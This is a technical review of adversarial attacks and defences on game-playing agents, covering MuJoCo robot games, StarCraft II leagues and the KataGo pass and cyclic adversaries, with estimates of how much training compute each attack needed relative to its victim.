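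Then they ran the attack again on the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first had, and they also beat the original runner. If the retraining took 20 million timesteps, as training an adversary did, the defender used 40 million on the first adversary and the retraining, and the attacker needed another 20 million to beat the retrained runner. Adding the defender's 40 million to the victim's training leaves the ratio for one run almost unchanged, at 1.4% to 2.8%.

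The new adversaries win by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, so the defence apparently did stop them from toppling it without contact. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that many rounds of retraining might protect against a range of attacks.

Later results on retraining are mixed. The runner that Wu and colleagues retrained won more than 95% of games against their adversary but only 16% against a normal opponent. Guo and colleagues retrained a runner for 10 million timesteps on an even mixture of adversarial and normal games. It won 93% of games against the adversary, and its win rate against a normal opponent fell only from 60% to 59%. Retraining against one adversary gives less protection against a stronger one. In Bui and colleagues' tests, a runner retrained against Gleave and colleagues' adversary won only 46% of games against a newer adversary, while a runner retrained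 against the newer one won 88%.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, tried repeated rounds of retraining, but the process didn't converge and the retrained victims remained vulnerable. They proposed training both players towards a Nash equilibrium from the start, which takes more compute than self-play. They attacked the resulting victims with the methods of Gleave and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, for up to 30 million timesteps in the MuJoCo games. On average, the adversaries won no more often than the victim's ordinary opponent.

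That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because in *You Shall Not Pass* one side's ordinary opponent already wins 76% of games. The proof that the method reaches an equilibrium also holds only with unlimited training. The failed attacks had budgets similar to those of the attacks that succeeded against the older victims, which suggests that the ratio has risen but doesn't show by how much.

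## Experiments with StarCraft and other video games

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build bases, train armies and try to destroy each other's bases. Each player picks one of three races with different units (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) and sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. Researchers have trained some exploiters to attack a StarCraft agent that has finished training, as in the robot games, and others to help an agent improve by playing against it while it is still learning. Neither setting gives as clear a compute ratio as the robot games, but the second allows some rough estimates.

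### An attack with a 98% win rate

Guo and colleagues included StarCraft II in their 2021 study alongside the four robot games. At the peaks of the average learning curves, their adversary won 98% of its games against the victim, while one trained with Gleave and colleagues' method won 31%. Across six paired runs, the gap averaged 57 percentage points.

The gap comes from the game's reward scheme. A StarCraft agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, plus smaller rewards during play for killing enemy units and gathering resources. These extra rewards make the game no longer zero-sum, since an adversary can earn reward by gathering resources without reducing the victim's reward. The older method maximises only the adversary's own reward, so it can make progress without hurting the victim. Guo and colleagues' method maximises the difference between the two players' expected future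 rewards, as it did in the robot games.

The method trains one network to predict the adversary's future reward and another to predict the victim's. Both networks see only what the adversary sees. After each batch of games, the method works out how much each of the adversary's actions raised or lowered each player's reward compared with these predictions. It then makes an action more likely if the action helped the adversary more than it helped the victim. Suppose a raid on the victim's workers leaves the adversary 0.1 below its prediction and the victim 0.4 below its own. The older method makes such raids less likely because the adversary lost reward, but the new one makes them more likely because the adversary's change minus the victim's is −0.1 − (−0.4) = +0.3.

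An adversary trained only to lower the victim's reward almost never won or tied a StarCraft game. Guo and colleagues explain that the players start in different corners of a large map, so by the time the adversary reaches the victim's base, the victim has an army strong enough to beat it.

In a control experiment, Guo and colleagues removed the rewards for kills and resources, leaving only the result of the game, and both methods then won 98% of games. The gap between 98% and 31% therefore depended on the extra rewards. Attackers can choose their own adversary's reward, so anyone using the older method could have reached 98% by rewarding only the result. The new method's advantage is speed. It levelled off after about 0.8 million training iterations with the extra rewards, compared with 1.6 million without them.

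### How strong the victim was

The game's built-in opponents follow fixed rules, so Guo and colleagues trained their own victim with PPO. It plays only Zerg against Zerg and chooses among 165 ready-made actions, each combining several basic commands. They used a small map because training on a full-sized one takes too much compute. An earlier agent needed about two days on more than 3,000 CPUs.

The victim won more than 94% of its games against every built-in opponent up to the Elite level. DeepMind (2019) equates Elite with a human player at around gold, the third-lowest of the game's seven leagues. The victim therefore probably played at the level of a decent amateur on its small map. Guo and colleagues report no games between the victim and people, and nothing suggests that it was superhuman.

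The adversary trained for 1.05 million iterations. Guo and colleagues don't say how long the victim trained or on what hardware, so the compute ratio can't be calculated.

The StarCraft victim's training may have been short. When Guo and colleagues retrained it for 2.2 million iterations on an even mixture of adversarial and normal games, its win rate against a second PPO agent rose from 46% to 83%. The same treatment barely changed the robot runner's ordinary skill. The StarCraft victim had therefore probably not come close to the best its training method could achieve. If its original training was about as long as the retraining, the adversary's ratio would be near 50%, far above the few per cent measured for robots, but this is a guess.

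It is also unclear whether the adversary found an exploit or just became a better player. Three results favour the second explanation:

- **Blinding the victim:** hiding the opponent from the victim raised its win rate against the older method's adversary from 18% to 65%, so the victim can still play reasonably well without that information. Against the new adversary, its win rate rose only from 1% to 4%.
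- **Playing a different agent:** the new adversary avoided defeat in 92% of games against the second PPO agent, which it had never met in training. Against its own victim, the figure was 98%.
- **Training on a weaker victim:** an adversary trained against a less practised version of the victim still beat the original in 90% of games.

Wang and colleagues' non-transitivity test could settle the matter. The built-in opponents would be obvious candidates for the third player, but Guo and colleagues don't report any games between the adversary and those opponents.

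The retrained victim avoided defeat in 89% of games against the new adversary, up from 2%. A victim retrained against the older method's adversary did so in only 4% of games against the new one. Guo and colleagues didn't train a fresh adversary against either retrained victim, so the 89% measures protection against one known opponent. In the robot games, fresh attacks on retrained victims succeeded.

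### AlphaStar's league

The strongest StarCraft agents have met exploiters throughout their training. In 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, described AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that ranked above 99.8% of rated human players on the game's official server. It first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. Its developers then trained 12 copies against one another in what they call a league, because ordinary self-play in StarCraft tends to go round in circles. Each race had four agents, of three types:

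- **Main agents** (one per race) are the intended product. They play about a third of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against past members of the league. They never restart.
- **Main exploiters** (one per race) look for weaknesses in the main agents. A main exploiter saves a copy of itself to the league once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps if it doesn't get that far. It then restarts from the policy that imitates people.
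- **League exploiters** (two per race) look for strategies that beat every member of the league. They save a copy on reaching the same 70% mark or after 2 billion steps, and then restart with a probability of 25%.

Main agents mostly practise against the past players that give them the most trouble. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, it picks that opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x) raised to some power. When the power is 1, an opponent the agent beats half the time comes up five times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. An opponent it always beats never comes up. The agent therefore practises a lot against an exploit that works on it, even if only one past player uses that exploit.

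Vinyals and colleagues tested the value of exploiters in a smaller experiment with one race and one map. Main agents that trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

The full league saved almost 900 players. Among them, Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each player beats the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 200 cycles among main agents alone and about 3 million that included at least one exploiter. Anyone who had seen only the main agents would have thought that strong StarCraft play was close to transitive, which is the danger Balduzzi and colleagues warned of.

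### What an AlphaStar exploiter cost

Each of the 12 agents in DeepMind's AlphaStar league trained for 44 days on 32 third-generation TPUs, Google's chips for running neural networks. That is 1,408 TPU-days per agent and 16,896 for the league. Nine of the agents were exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in other agents. Together they used 12,672 TPU-days, three times as much as the three main agents.

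The 3-to-1 figure isn't a compute ratio, because it adds up dozens of separate attempts. A single attempt was much cheaper. An agent's training processed about 50,000 steps per second, so a main exploiter reached its limit of 4 billion steps in about 22 hours. The main agents trained for 44 days on the same hardware, so one attempt cost about 2% of a main agent's league training. (This leaves out the imitation stage, which both agents shared.)

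If a main exploiter had beaten the finished main agents in 70% of games, its compute ratio would have been about 2%. Vinyals and colleagues don't say whether any did. They report that the main exploiters' performance fell during training, which they take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust.

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) draw a more pessimistic conclusion about robustness from AlphaStar's published ratings. League exploiters restarted about every two days on average, which is about 5% of the main agent's 44 days of training, yet their ratings kept climbing throughout. Han and colleagues infer that an exploiter starting from the imitation policy could soon compete with a main agent that had never restarted.

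Ratings, however, summarise results against the whole league, and a high rating doesn't mean that an exploiter beat the current main agent. Han and colleagues observe that AlphaStar's main exploiters rarely caught up with the main agents late in training. I read the ratings as evidence that training a strong StarCraft player took little compute once the imitation policy existed, but as weak evidence of how much compute it takes to beat AlphaStar.

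The league's exploiters started from the same imitation policy as their targets, which an outside attacker would have to obtain or rebuild. A main exploiter that was losing badly could also practise against earlier, weaker versions of the main agents, while an outsider may have only the finished program. The outsider's task is easier in one respect, because a finished agent stays fixed, while the league's main agents kept learning to counter whatever their exploiters found.

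AlphaStar earned its official ranking under anonymous accounts, so its opponents couldn't study it over many games. Vinyals and colleagues note that this test doesn't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play. Even so, some human players beat it with unusual openings.

### Leagues with smaller budgets

Han and colleagues tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with far less compute and found that restarted exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent. An exploiter attempt as long as AlphaStar's would have taken them more than 10 days. Their imitation policy was also weaker, so each restart lost more progress. The exploiters' apparent speed in AlphaStar's league thus depended on a good starting policy and a lot of hardware.

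They solved this by letting exploiters build on earlier ones. At each restart, an exploiter in their final league copies a past exploiter that wins 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent. If there is none, the restarting exploiter returns to an imitation policy.

The final league allows a rough estimate of the compute ratio. It ran for 57 days and produced a main agent that won 11 of 12 games against players ranked Grandmaster, the game's top league. On the last day, this agent won more than half its games against each of the 583 saved players except a few of the newest exploiters. The main agent trained on 32 V100s and each exploiter on 8. If each exploiter built only on its own predecessors, it used at most a quarter of the main agent's league compute. The imitation stage took 43 hours on 144 GPUs, or about 258 GPU-days. Including this stage for both agents, the exploiter used at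 most 714 GPU-days and the main agent 2,082, a ratio of about 34%.

This is an upper bound for winning roughly half the games, which is a low threshold. The exploiters could also practise against earlier versions of the main agent, and they may have been good all-round players.

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues describe ROA-Star, a later program than AlphaStar, and compare the training compute of the two. They include TStarBot-X in the same table and calculate each program's total by multiplying its training speed by its running time.

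| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for one main agent | 32 TPUs | 32 V100s (training only) | 64 V100s |
| Days in the league | 44 | 57 | 50 |
| Training steps per second | 50,000 | 6,720 | 11,000 |
| Total training steps (billions) | 190 | 33 | 48 |

Huang and colleagues say that ROA-Star used orders of magnitude less compute than AlphaStar, but AlphaStar used four times as many training steps per agent. The difference is larger for the league as a whole, because AlphaStar's league covered three races and ROA-Star's covered only Protoss.

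Huang and colleagues also rebuilt AlphaStar's league on their own hardware and ran it for 10 days. Its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding a weakness in a strong agent by searching freely. ROA-Star gives its exploiters narrower tasks. Some start from the main agent's latest weights and refine a strategy that already works well for it, while others practise strategies the main agent has trouble carrying out.

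The main agents from both 10-day leagues then played every saved player in either league. ROA-Star's agent won at least 44% of its games against each opponent. The rebuilt AlphaStar agent won 70% on average but only 1% against its toughest opponent. That opponent had trained for at most 10 days with the same resources, so its compute ratio was probably no higher than about 100%. An average win rate can therefore hide a severe weakness, although this opponent may simply have been a better player.

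### Training towards an equilibrium

A league makes an agent harder to exploit without promising anything about opponents it hasn't met. *PATROL*, the 2023 defence by Guo and colleagues, comes with a proof that covers every opponent. If training ends with the policies π₁ and π₂ for the two players, then for any other opponent policy π

V(π₁, π₂) ≤ V(π₁, π) + ε

where V is the first player's expected reward and ε is an error term. No adversary can push the first player's reward more than ε below what it gets against π₂. The same holds for the second player with the roles reversed.

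The training method keeps several candidate policies for each side. In each round, every candidate trains with PPO against the opposing candidate that currently does best against it. This is meant to shrink the gap between the payoff a player can guarantee itself and the payoff its opponent can limit it to, a gap that is zero at an equilibrium.

The guarantee applies only to zero-sum games in which both players act at once, so it doesn't cover Go. It also assumes that the network's estimate of V is a smooth function. Keeping the error below ε takes a number of training games proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many games. Guo and colleagues add that the guaranteed level of performance varies from game to game, and that they can't promise any specific win rate.

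The experiments used two candidates per side, so the "strongest opponent" in each round was the better of two. That seems very few for StarCraft, where AlphaStar's league had hundreds of players. The method did find the known equilibrium in all seven toy games that Guo and colleagues tried, while the self-play methods often failed to converge.

In StarCraft II, the two PATROL agents won 76% and 74% of their games against agents trained by ordinary self-play. The two attacks that had failed against PATROL's robots also failed against these agents, after up to 1.05 million steps. On average, the adversaries won less often than each victim's own training partner, which won 48% of games against one agent and 52% against the other. The defence also withstood the 2021 attack that maximises the difference in rewards. Results were similar in a simulated version of the video game *Pong*, where the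 attacks ran for up to 7 million steps.

As in the robot games, the failed attacks do not set an upper bound on the compute ratio. In StarCraft, they had a budget of 1.05 million steps, the same as Guo and colleagues used in 2021 against a weaker kind of victim.

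## Attacks on the standard KataGo program

The frozen victims in the robot and StarCraft experiments probably played no better than human amateurs. Wang and colleagues attacked a much stronger victim, the best KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time. The network was released in June 2022 and is superhuman when it uses search. Its developers recorded enough about its training that the compute can be estimated. Wang and colleagues trained two adversaries against it. The pass adversary, which gets KataGo to end the game too early, took about 0.13% as much compute to train as KataGo did. The cyclic adversary, which captures large ring-shaped groups of stones, took about 14%.

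### How the adversaries trained

Both adversaries trained by victim-play with a modified tree search. An ordinary Go program's search is designed for an opponent who replies well, but an adversary's plans depend on bad replies. Suppose the adversary can set a trap that fails if the victim defends a certain group and wins otherwise, and the victim's policy head gives the defending move a probability of 5%. An ordinary search finds the defence and scores the trap near −1. If the search instead draws the victim's replies from the victim's policy head, 95% of its simulations follow a reply that loses for the victim, and the trap scores about 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.90.

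Wang and colleagues call their version of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) Adversarial MCTS. On the adversary's turns in the tree, the search follows the move that scores highest under KataGo's usual formula, using the adversary's own network. On the victim's turns, it runs the victim's network and samples a move from the policy head's probabilities. The averages and visit counts that decide the final move include only finished games and positions where the adversary is to play, presumably because the adversary's network never trains on the victim's turns and its estimates there would be unreliable.

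This method models a victim that doesn't search. A searching victim defends more often than its policy head alone would, so the adversary overrates some of its traps. Wang and colleagues also built a recursive version, which runs the victim's complete search every time the victim moves inside the adversary's tree. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, that would take about 1.2 million evaluations of the victim's network (300 × 4,096) for each move the adversary makes. They trained both adversaries with the non-recursive version and used the recursive one only for tests.

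The adversary starts from random weights, so at first it loses almost every game. Timbers and colleagues think the same problem stalled their chess exploiters. KataGo's training code helps because the network also learns to predict the opponent's next move and which player will own each point of the board. Lost games supply training targets for these predictions too.

Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly strong opponents. The pass adversary faced six published versions of KataGo's network, saved at different points in its training, which played without search. The first came from about a quarter of the way through training. The adversary moved to the next version each time it won more than half its games.

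The cyclic adversary's curriculum had 28 stages. The adversary first played a very early version of KataGo with a network no larger than its own. Ten stages later it faced the final network without search. After that the opponent's network stayed the same, but its visits per move roughly doubled at each stage, from 2 to 131,072. The adversary had to win 75% of its games before each increase.

### The pass attack

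The pass adversary secures one corner of the board and scatters stones across the rest, where KataGo is dominant. When KataGo passes, the adversary passes too and the game ends. The corner contains no KataGo stones, so the adversary scores all of it, but KataGo's much larger area contains stray adversary stones, so the empty points there count for neither side.

The pass adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo without search. Its training took 20.4 V100 GPU-days and about 92,000 games. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its network always gave it a better than 99.5% chance of winning and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but KataGo lost one move later, by an average of 86 points.

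The 0.13% ratio applies only to a victim that doesn't search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional. With only 8 visits per move, KataGo lost just 15% of its games to the pass adversary. Recursive search raised the adversary's win rate at 8 visits to 88%, but its win rate was only 8% at 16 visits, and the attack no longer worked at 32. KataGo needs about 128 visits to be superhuman, so the pass adversary never beat a superhuman player.

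Some attacks on KataGo without search need no training. Wang and colleagues wrote a simple program that plays random moves as close to the edge of the board as it can. It won 45% of its games as White, usually because of the extra points White receives, but almost none as Black. Both this program and one that played random legal moves anywhere on the board won every game against the pass adversary's first training opponent, an older version of KataGo playing without search. This makes it less surprising that the pass attack took so little compute. None of these simple programs did well against KataGo with 4 or more visits.

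### The dispute over scoring rules

After the pass attack became public, some people objected that KataGo had done nothing wrong, because it was playing by human conventions and the adversary had won on a technicality. Under those conventions, the players would agree that the adversary's scattered stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win easily. KataGo has optional features for playing this way, including one that encourages it to pass when the game is nearly over.

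Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched those features off. They played most of the games with a command for matches between programs, which doesn't support the features. KataGo's training covered many variations of the rules, and the network receives the current rules as part of its input. The rules in the experiment were at least as common in that training as any other set. David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimated their share at a few per cent, or as much as 10% to 20% if near-identical rules count as the same. All the rule sets that KataGo supports also score the board automatically, without agreement between the players.

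KataGo's network had the correct rules as input and still predicted an easy win just before losing, which answers the claim that it was following different rules. A network could also learn to predict the results of these games. The adversary's own network, which is much smaller, predicted an adversary win 98.6% of the time, and the adversary actually won 98.8% of the time.

A weaker form of the objection still stands. The pass attack exploits a mistake about when to end the game, and a person watching would say that KataGo had outplayed its opponent. The 0.13% fairly measures the compute it took to beat this network under its own rules, but not the compute it takes to beat KataGo in the fighting over territory and captures that makes up most of a game of Go. To test the latter, Wang and colleagues removed the mistake and repeated the attack.

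### The patch and the cyclic attack

The patch prevents KataGo from passing until its only legal moves are inside territory that an algorithm can prove is safe. The pass adversary then lost all 1,000 games of one test and all 1,600 of another. The patched program is almost as strong as the original in ordinary play, winning 45.6% of games between the two without search and 46.1% at 2,048 visits.

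The patch also introduced a weakness. In some positions, called seki, whoever moves first in a shared area loses their stones there, so neither player should move there. The patched program may be unable to pass and have to make the losing move. Wang and colleagues discovered this when another adversary, started from an early KataGo network's weights, learned to set up such positions. That adversary beat the patched program but lost to the original. A new adversary's wins therefore count as evidence about KataGo only if it also beats the unpatched program.

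The cyclic adversary passes this test. *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, describes a typical win against the patched program at 1,600 visits per move. The description is based on commentary by Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team. The adversary plays poorly from the start, and by move 9 KataGo's network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20 the adversary begins a small square group that looks dead by normal standards, and KataGo surrounds it. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounds KataGo's encircling stones, which by then form a ring.

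KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, and Pelrine thinks that someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move. But KataGo played elsewhere and lost by 83.5 points. In another game, at 4,096 visits, KataGo's predicted chance of winning fell from 91% at move 248 to below 1% at move 250, then rose to above 99% at move 254. The adversary captured KataGo's ring at move 273.

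Wu suggests that the network miscounts the liberties of a ring. Information about a group passes from point to point through the network's layers. In a ring, it can travel all the way round to where it started, and the network may then count the same liberties again and evaluate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and changed one or two stones to break it, leaving the best move and the safety of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently, which fits Wu's idea. This shows that the ring shape causes the misjudgement, but not that double counting is the mechanism.

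The scoring dispute doesn't affect these results. *Cyclic attack*, a page of game records on the same website, explains that games against the patched program usually continue until every point on the board belongs to a provably safe area. By then the adversary has already captured the ring, and a human referee would score the game the same way.

### How far search protects KataGo

The cyclic adversary always searches 600 visits per move. The table gives its win rates against KataGo with and without the patch.

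| KataGo's visits per move | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% of 1,000 games | 100% of 1,048 games |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 games | not tested |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 games | not tested |

With only fifty games played at 10 million visits, the adversary's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. To finish these games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues ran 1,024 branches of KataGo's search in parallel, which makes the program somewhat weaker than running the same number of visits in sequence. Even so, KataGo lost most of the games while using a number of visits that takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

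*Cyclic attack* lists six wins and two losses for the adversary at 10 million visits. The wins are by 89.5 to 167.5 points, and the losses are by 127.5 and 282.5. The result depends heavily on the ring, because the adversary gives up most of the board to build the trap and is hopelessly behind if the trap fails.

More search does help KataGo. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. Against the fully trained adversary, KataGo has to look further ahead. In that adversary's wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the last chance to escape came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves in the earlier adversary's wins. The team also gave KataGo a billion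 visits in five positions from games it had lost at 1 million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary could probably win more often against deep search without further training. It lost 9 of its 50 games against the victim at 1 million visits, and Pelrine found that in 5 of those losses it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. Switching to the recursive search corrected all five mistakes. Three of the corrections needed 100 visits or fewer for each simulated reply, which would add about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, or about 6% of the victim's 1 million.

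### What each win rate cost

Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary on four types of graphics chip, using the equivalent of 2,223 V100 GPU-days. Two versions of the A100 account for about 70% of that total. A 10% error in the conversion rate for those chips would change the compute ratio by only about one percentage point.

The adversary was winning most of its games well before its training ended. The table shows its win rate during training against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The first row comes from Tseng and colleagues' record of the earliest version that could beat the final network without search. The last two columns use the two published estimates of KataGo's training compute.

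| Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Ratio, if KataGo took 15,881 | Ratio, if KataGo took 21,681 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | near 0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 750 | 64.6% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| 1,206 | 94% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| 2,223 | 95.7% | 14.0% | 10.3% |

These results set upper bounds on the patched program's relative training-compute-robustness at 4,096 visits. The bound is 4.7% for winning half the games (the 50% level) and 7.6% for winning 90% of them (the 10% level). The final 1,017 GPU-days, nearly half the total, brought the ratio to the well-known 14% but raised the win rate at this amount of search by less than two percentage points.

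That last stretch of training probably mattered more against deeper search, because the curriculum ended with victims that searched up to 131,072 visits per move. The deeper traps in the fully trained adversary's games are consistent with this. The 7.6% figure is therefore the relevant one for beating KataGo as people normally run it, and the 14% figure is the relevant one for victims with a million visits or more.

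The adversary improved unevenly during training. An expert who reviewed sampled games found no consistent strategy early on. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary beat the final network, when that network played without search, by leaving a large group short of liberties amid many small threats. This almost never worked when the network used 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings, but it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million of its 545 million training steps. Its early ring attacks gave KataGo too little time to make a mistake, because with search the program could detect the capture two or three moves ahead.

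The total excludes the pass adversary, whose 20.4 GPU-days would add less than 1%, and the adversary that learned to exploit the patch. But about 11% of the cyclic adversary's training games used boards of 11 by 11 or smaller, where its attack doesn't work, so an attacker interested only in the full-sized board could probably use somewhat less compute.

### Estimating KataGo's training compute

Nobody logged the whole of KataGo's training. The first part, which its developers call the third major run, used private hardware, and they recorded how many V100s ran for how long:

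14 days × 28 + 24 days × 36 + 119 days × 46 = 6,730 GPU-days

Training then moved to a public project in which volunteers generate games on their own computers. There is no comparable record of that work, but the project does count rows of training data, each of which holds one position with its training targets. The third major run ended with about 1.23 billion rows, and the network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 2.90 billion. If every row takes the same compute, the total is

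6,730 × 2.90 / 1.23 ≈ 15,900 GPU-days

Wang and colleagues give 15,881 as a lower bound because the volunteers' rows probably took more compute than the earlier ones. The third major run used small networks at first, while the volunteers ran only large ones. The volunteers' programs also searched more, with 1,500 visits in a full search instead of 1,000. However, KataGo stores and reuses network evaluations, which typically saves 20% to 50% of the work of a search, and the volunteers may have saved more this way than the earlier run did.

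Tseng and colleagues corrected for the first two factors. They looked only at the last 118.5 days of the third major run, when the networks were already large. In that period, 46 V100s generated about 761 million rows, which works out at 7.2 GPU-days per million. They then raised this by 25% for the heavier search, to about 9.0. The volunteers had added 1,669 million rows by the time of the attacked network, so the total is

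6,730 + 1,669 × 7.165 × 1.25 ≈ 21,681 GPU-days

With this denominator, the cyclic adversary's ratio falls from 14% to about 10%, and the pass adversary's from 0.13% to 0.09%. Tseng and colleagues' estimate is probably more accurate because it accounts for known differences between the two stages. The 25% is rough, however, because visits rose by 25% in the quick searches that KataGo uses for most moves but by 50% in the full searches that produce its best training data. Using 50% would raise the total to about 24,700 GPU-days and lower the cyclic adversary's ratio to 9%.

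Both estimates leave out KataGo's earlier training runs, including one that took 513 GPU-days and produced a stronger player than ELF OpenGo. KataGo's developers presumably learned from those runs, as the attackers learned from the pass attack, but this network was not trained on any data from the earlier runs.

### Fewer games, but more expensive ones

The cyclic adversary trained on about 1.01 million games and KataGo on about 56.6 million, so by games the ratio is only 1.8%. Dividing compute by games shows how much the average game cost in each run:

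| Training run | Games | GPU-days | Average per game (seconds on one V100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass adversary | 92,000 | 20.4 | 19 |
| KataGo | 56.6 million | 15,881–21,681 | 24–33 |
| Cyclic adversary | 1.01 million | 2,223 | 190 |

The cyclic adversary's games took six to eight times as much compute as KataGo's because of the victim's search. Against a victim without search, each pair of moves takes about 300 evaluations of KataGo's network, nearly all inside the adversary's own search. Against a victim with 131,072 visits, each pair takes over 131,000 evaluations, more than 400 times as many, before any reduction from reuse. The pass adversary never trained against a searching victim, so its games still took little compute.

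The early part of the cyclic adversary's training used little compute for the same reason. According to Tseng and colleagues' figures, the first 227 million training steps (42% of the total) took 164 GPU-days (7% of the compute).

The adversary's network is also much smaller than KataGo's. It has 6 blocks of layers with 96 channels (separate maps of the board that each layer computes), while KataGo's has 40 blocks with 256 channels. Evaluating KataGo's network once takes about 48 times as much arithmetic as evaluating the adversary's. A small network is evidently enough to learn how to build the trap, although the adversary also uses the victim's network whenever it searches.

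The adversary's small network saved little compute late in training. If it had been as large as KataGo's, each pair of moves would have taken about 300 more evaluations of a large network. That would have doubled the compute per game against a victim without search, but added only about 7% against one with 4,096 visits, because the victim's search already accounts for most of the compute. To lower the ratio much further, attackers would need to play fewer games against victims that search heavily.

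### Amateurs against the adversaries

The novice on the team played both adversaries, once with each colour, and won every game, beating the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass adversary by an overwhelming margin. The cyclic adversary's low rank on the KGS server suggests that most amateurs would also beat it. (The reverse is also possible: an expert on the team later learned to beat KataGo with the cyclic attack by hand.)

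The adversaries were at a disadvantage in these games because their search still predicted the opponent's replies with KataGo's network, and those predictions were often wrong because a person doesn't play like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, since the adversaries also do badly against some older versions of KataGo, but they didn't test this. Still, any strong all-round player would beat a novice even with bad predictions of the novice's moves, so the losses are good evidence that the adversaries are weak at Go in general.

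### A similar attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues (2022) attacked a different Go program, a private replica of AlphaZero, at about the same time. Their exploiter also used the victim's policy to choose the victim's moves in its own search and trained against a victim whose search grew over time. It won 90% of its games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits per move.

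The exploiter trained for 100,000 learning steps, each an update of its network on a batch of positions. The replica had trained for 800,000, so the ratio in steps is 12.5%. In each experiment, Timbers and colleagues used about 128 fourth-generation TPUs to generate games and 4 second-generation TPUs to update the network. Total compute can't be calculated from these chip counts without the length of the run, and the ratio in steps leaves out the compute used for each game, so the 12.5% is not directly comparable with KataGo's 14% or 10%.

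It is also unclear how strong the replica was, since it had never played against people or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through programs that it had played, using Elo ratings, a scale on which a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. The world's top player had a rating of 3,845 at the time. Their estimates vary widely:

- GnuGo, an old program that plays at about 10 or 11 kyu, implies a rating of 3,174 for the replica, which would place it among the top 300 human players.
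- Pachi, a stronger open-source program, implies either 3,419 or 3,813, depending on how much Pachi searches. The lower figure would place the replica around the world's top 100 and the higher one close to the very best.
- The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016 implies that the replica was about 30 points stronger than Lee.

All these estimates assume that strength is transitive across very large gaps. The replica was about 2,100 points above GnuGo. At that difference the weaker program almost never wins, so a tiny error in its win rate greatly changes the estimate. The comparison with Lee also assumes that programs and people lose strength in the same way when they have only a second to think.

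The replica at 800 visits therefore played at least as well as a very strong professional and may have been slightly superhuman. KataGo at 4,096 visits has an estimated rating more than 600 points above the best human's, so the cyclic adversary's wins are much clearer evidence that a superhuman program can lose to an opponent trained with a fraction of its compute.

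## Attacks on Go programs trained to resist

After the cyclic attack became known, KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the attack. Tseng and colleagues tested how much this defence and two others raise the compute needed to beat a Go program. The original cyclic adversary won few or no games against the defended programs, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them. Against defended versions of KataGo, the new adversaries' total compute ratios range from 5% to 26%, compared with 10% for the original attack. An attacker who already has an older adversary can need much less additional compute. One such attack took only 0.7% of the compute used to train its victim.

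### Seeding KataGo's training with rings

Large rings are rare in self-play, so KataGo's network had little practice at judging them. Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started a small share of its training games from positions that already contain a ring. At first they did this in 0.08% of games, using hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's games. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. The original adversary's win rate dropped sharply after several hundred million training steps and eventually reached zero.

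Wang and colleagues resumed their adversary's training against a KataGo network from May 2023, which had trained with this seeding for five months. After another 1,155 GPU-days, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, just short of the 50% needed to set a bound at that level.

Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. By their count, these had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much of the new training as the May 2023 network. Their first attack, the continuous adversary, started from the May 2023 adversary and trained against successive KataGo networks released between August and December 2023. It won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The adversary's stones inside the ring nearly always have the same shape. The team suspects that seeding left fewer kinds of ring to exploit, so the adversary had to specialise.

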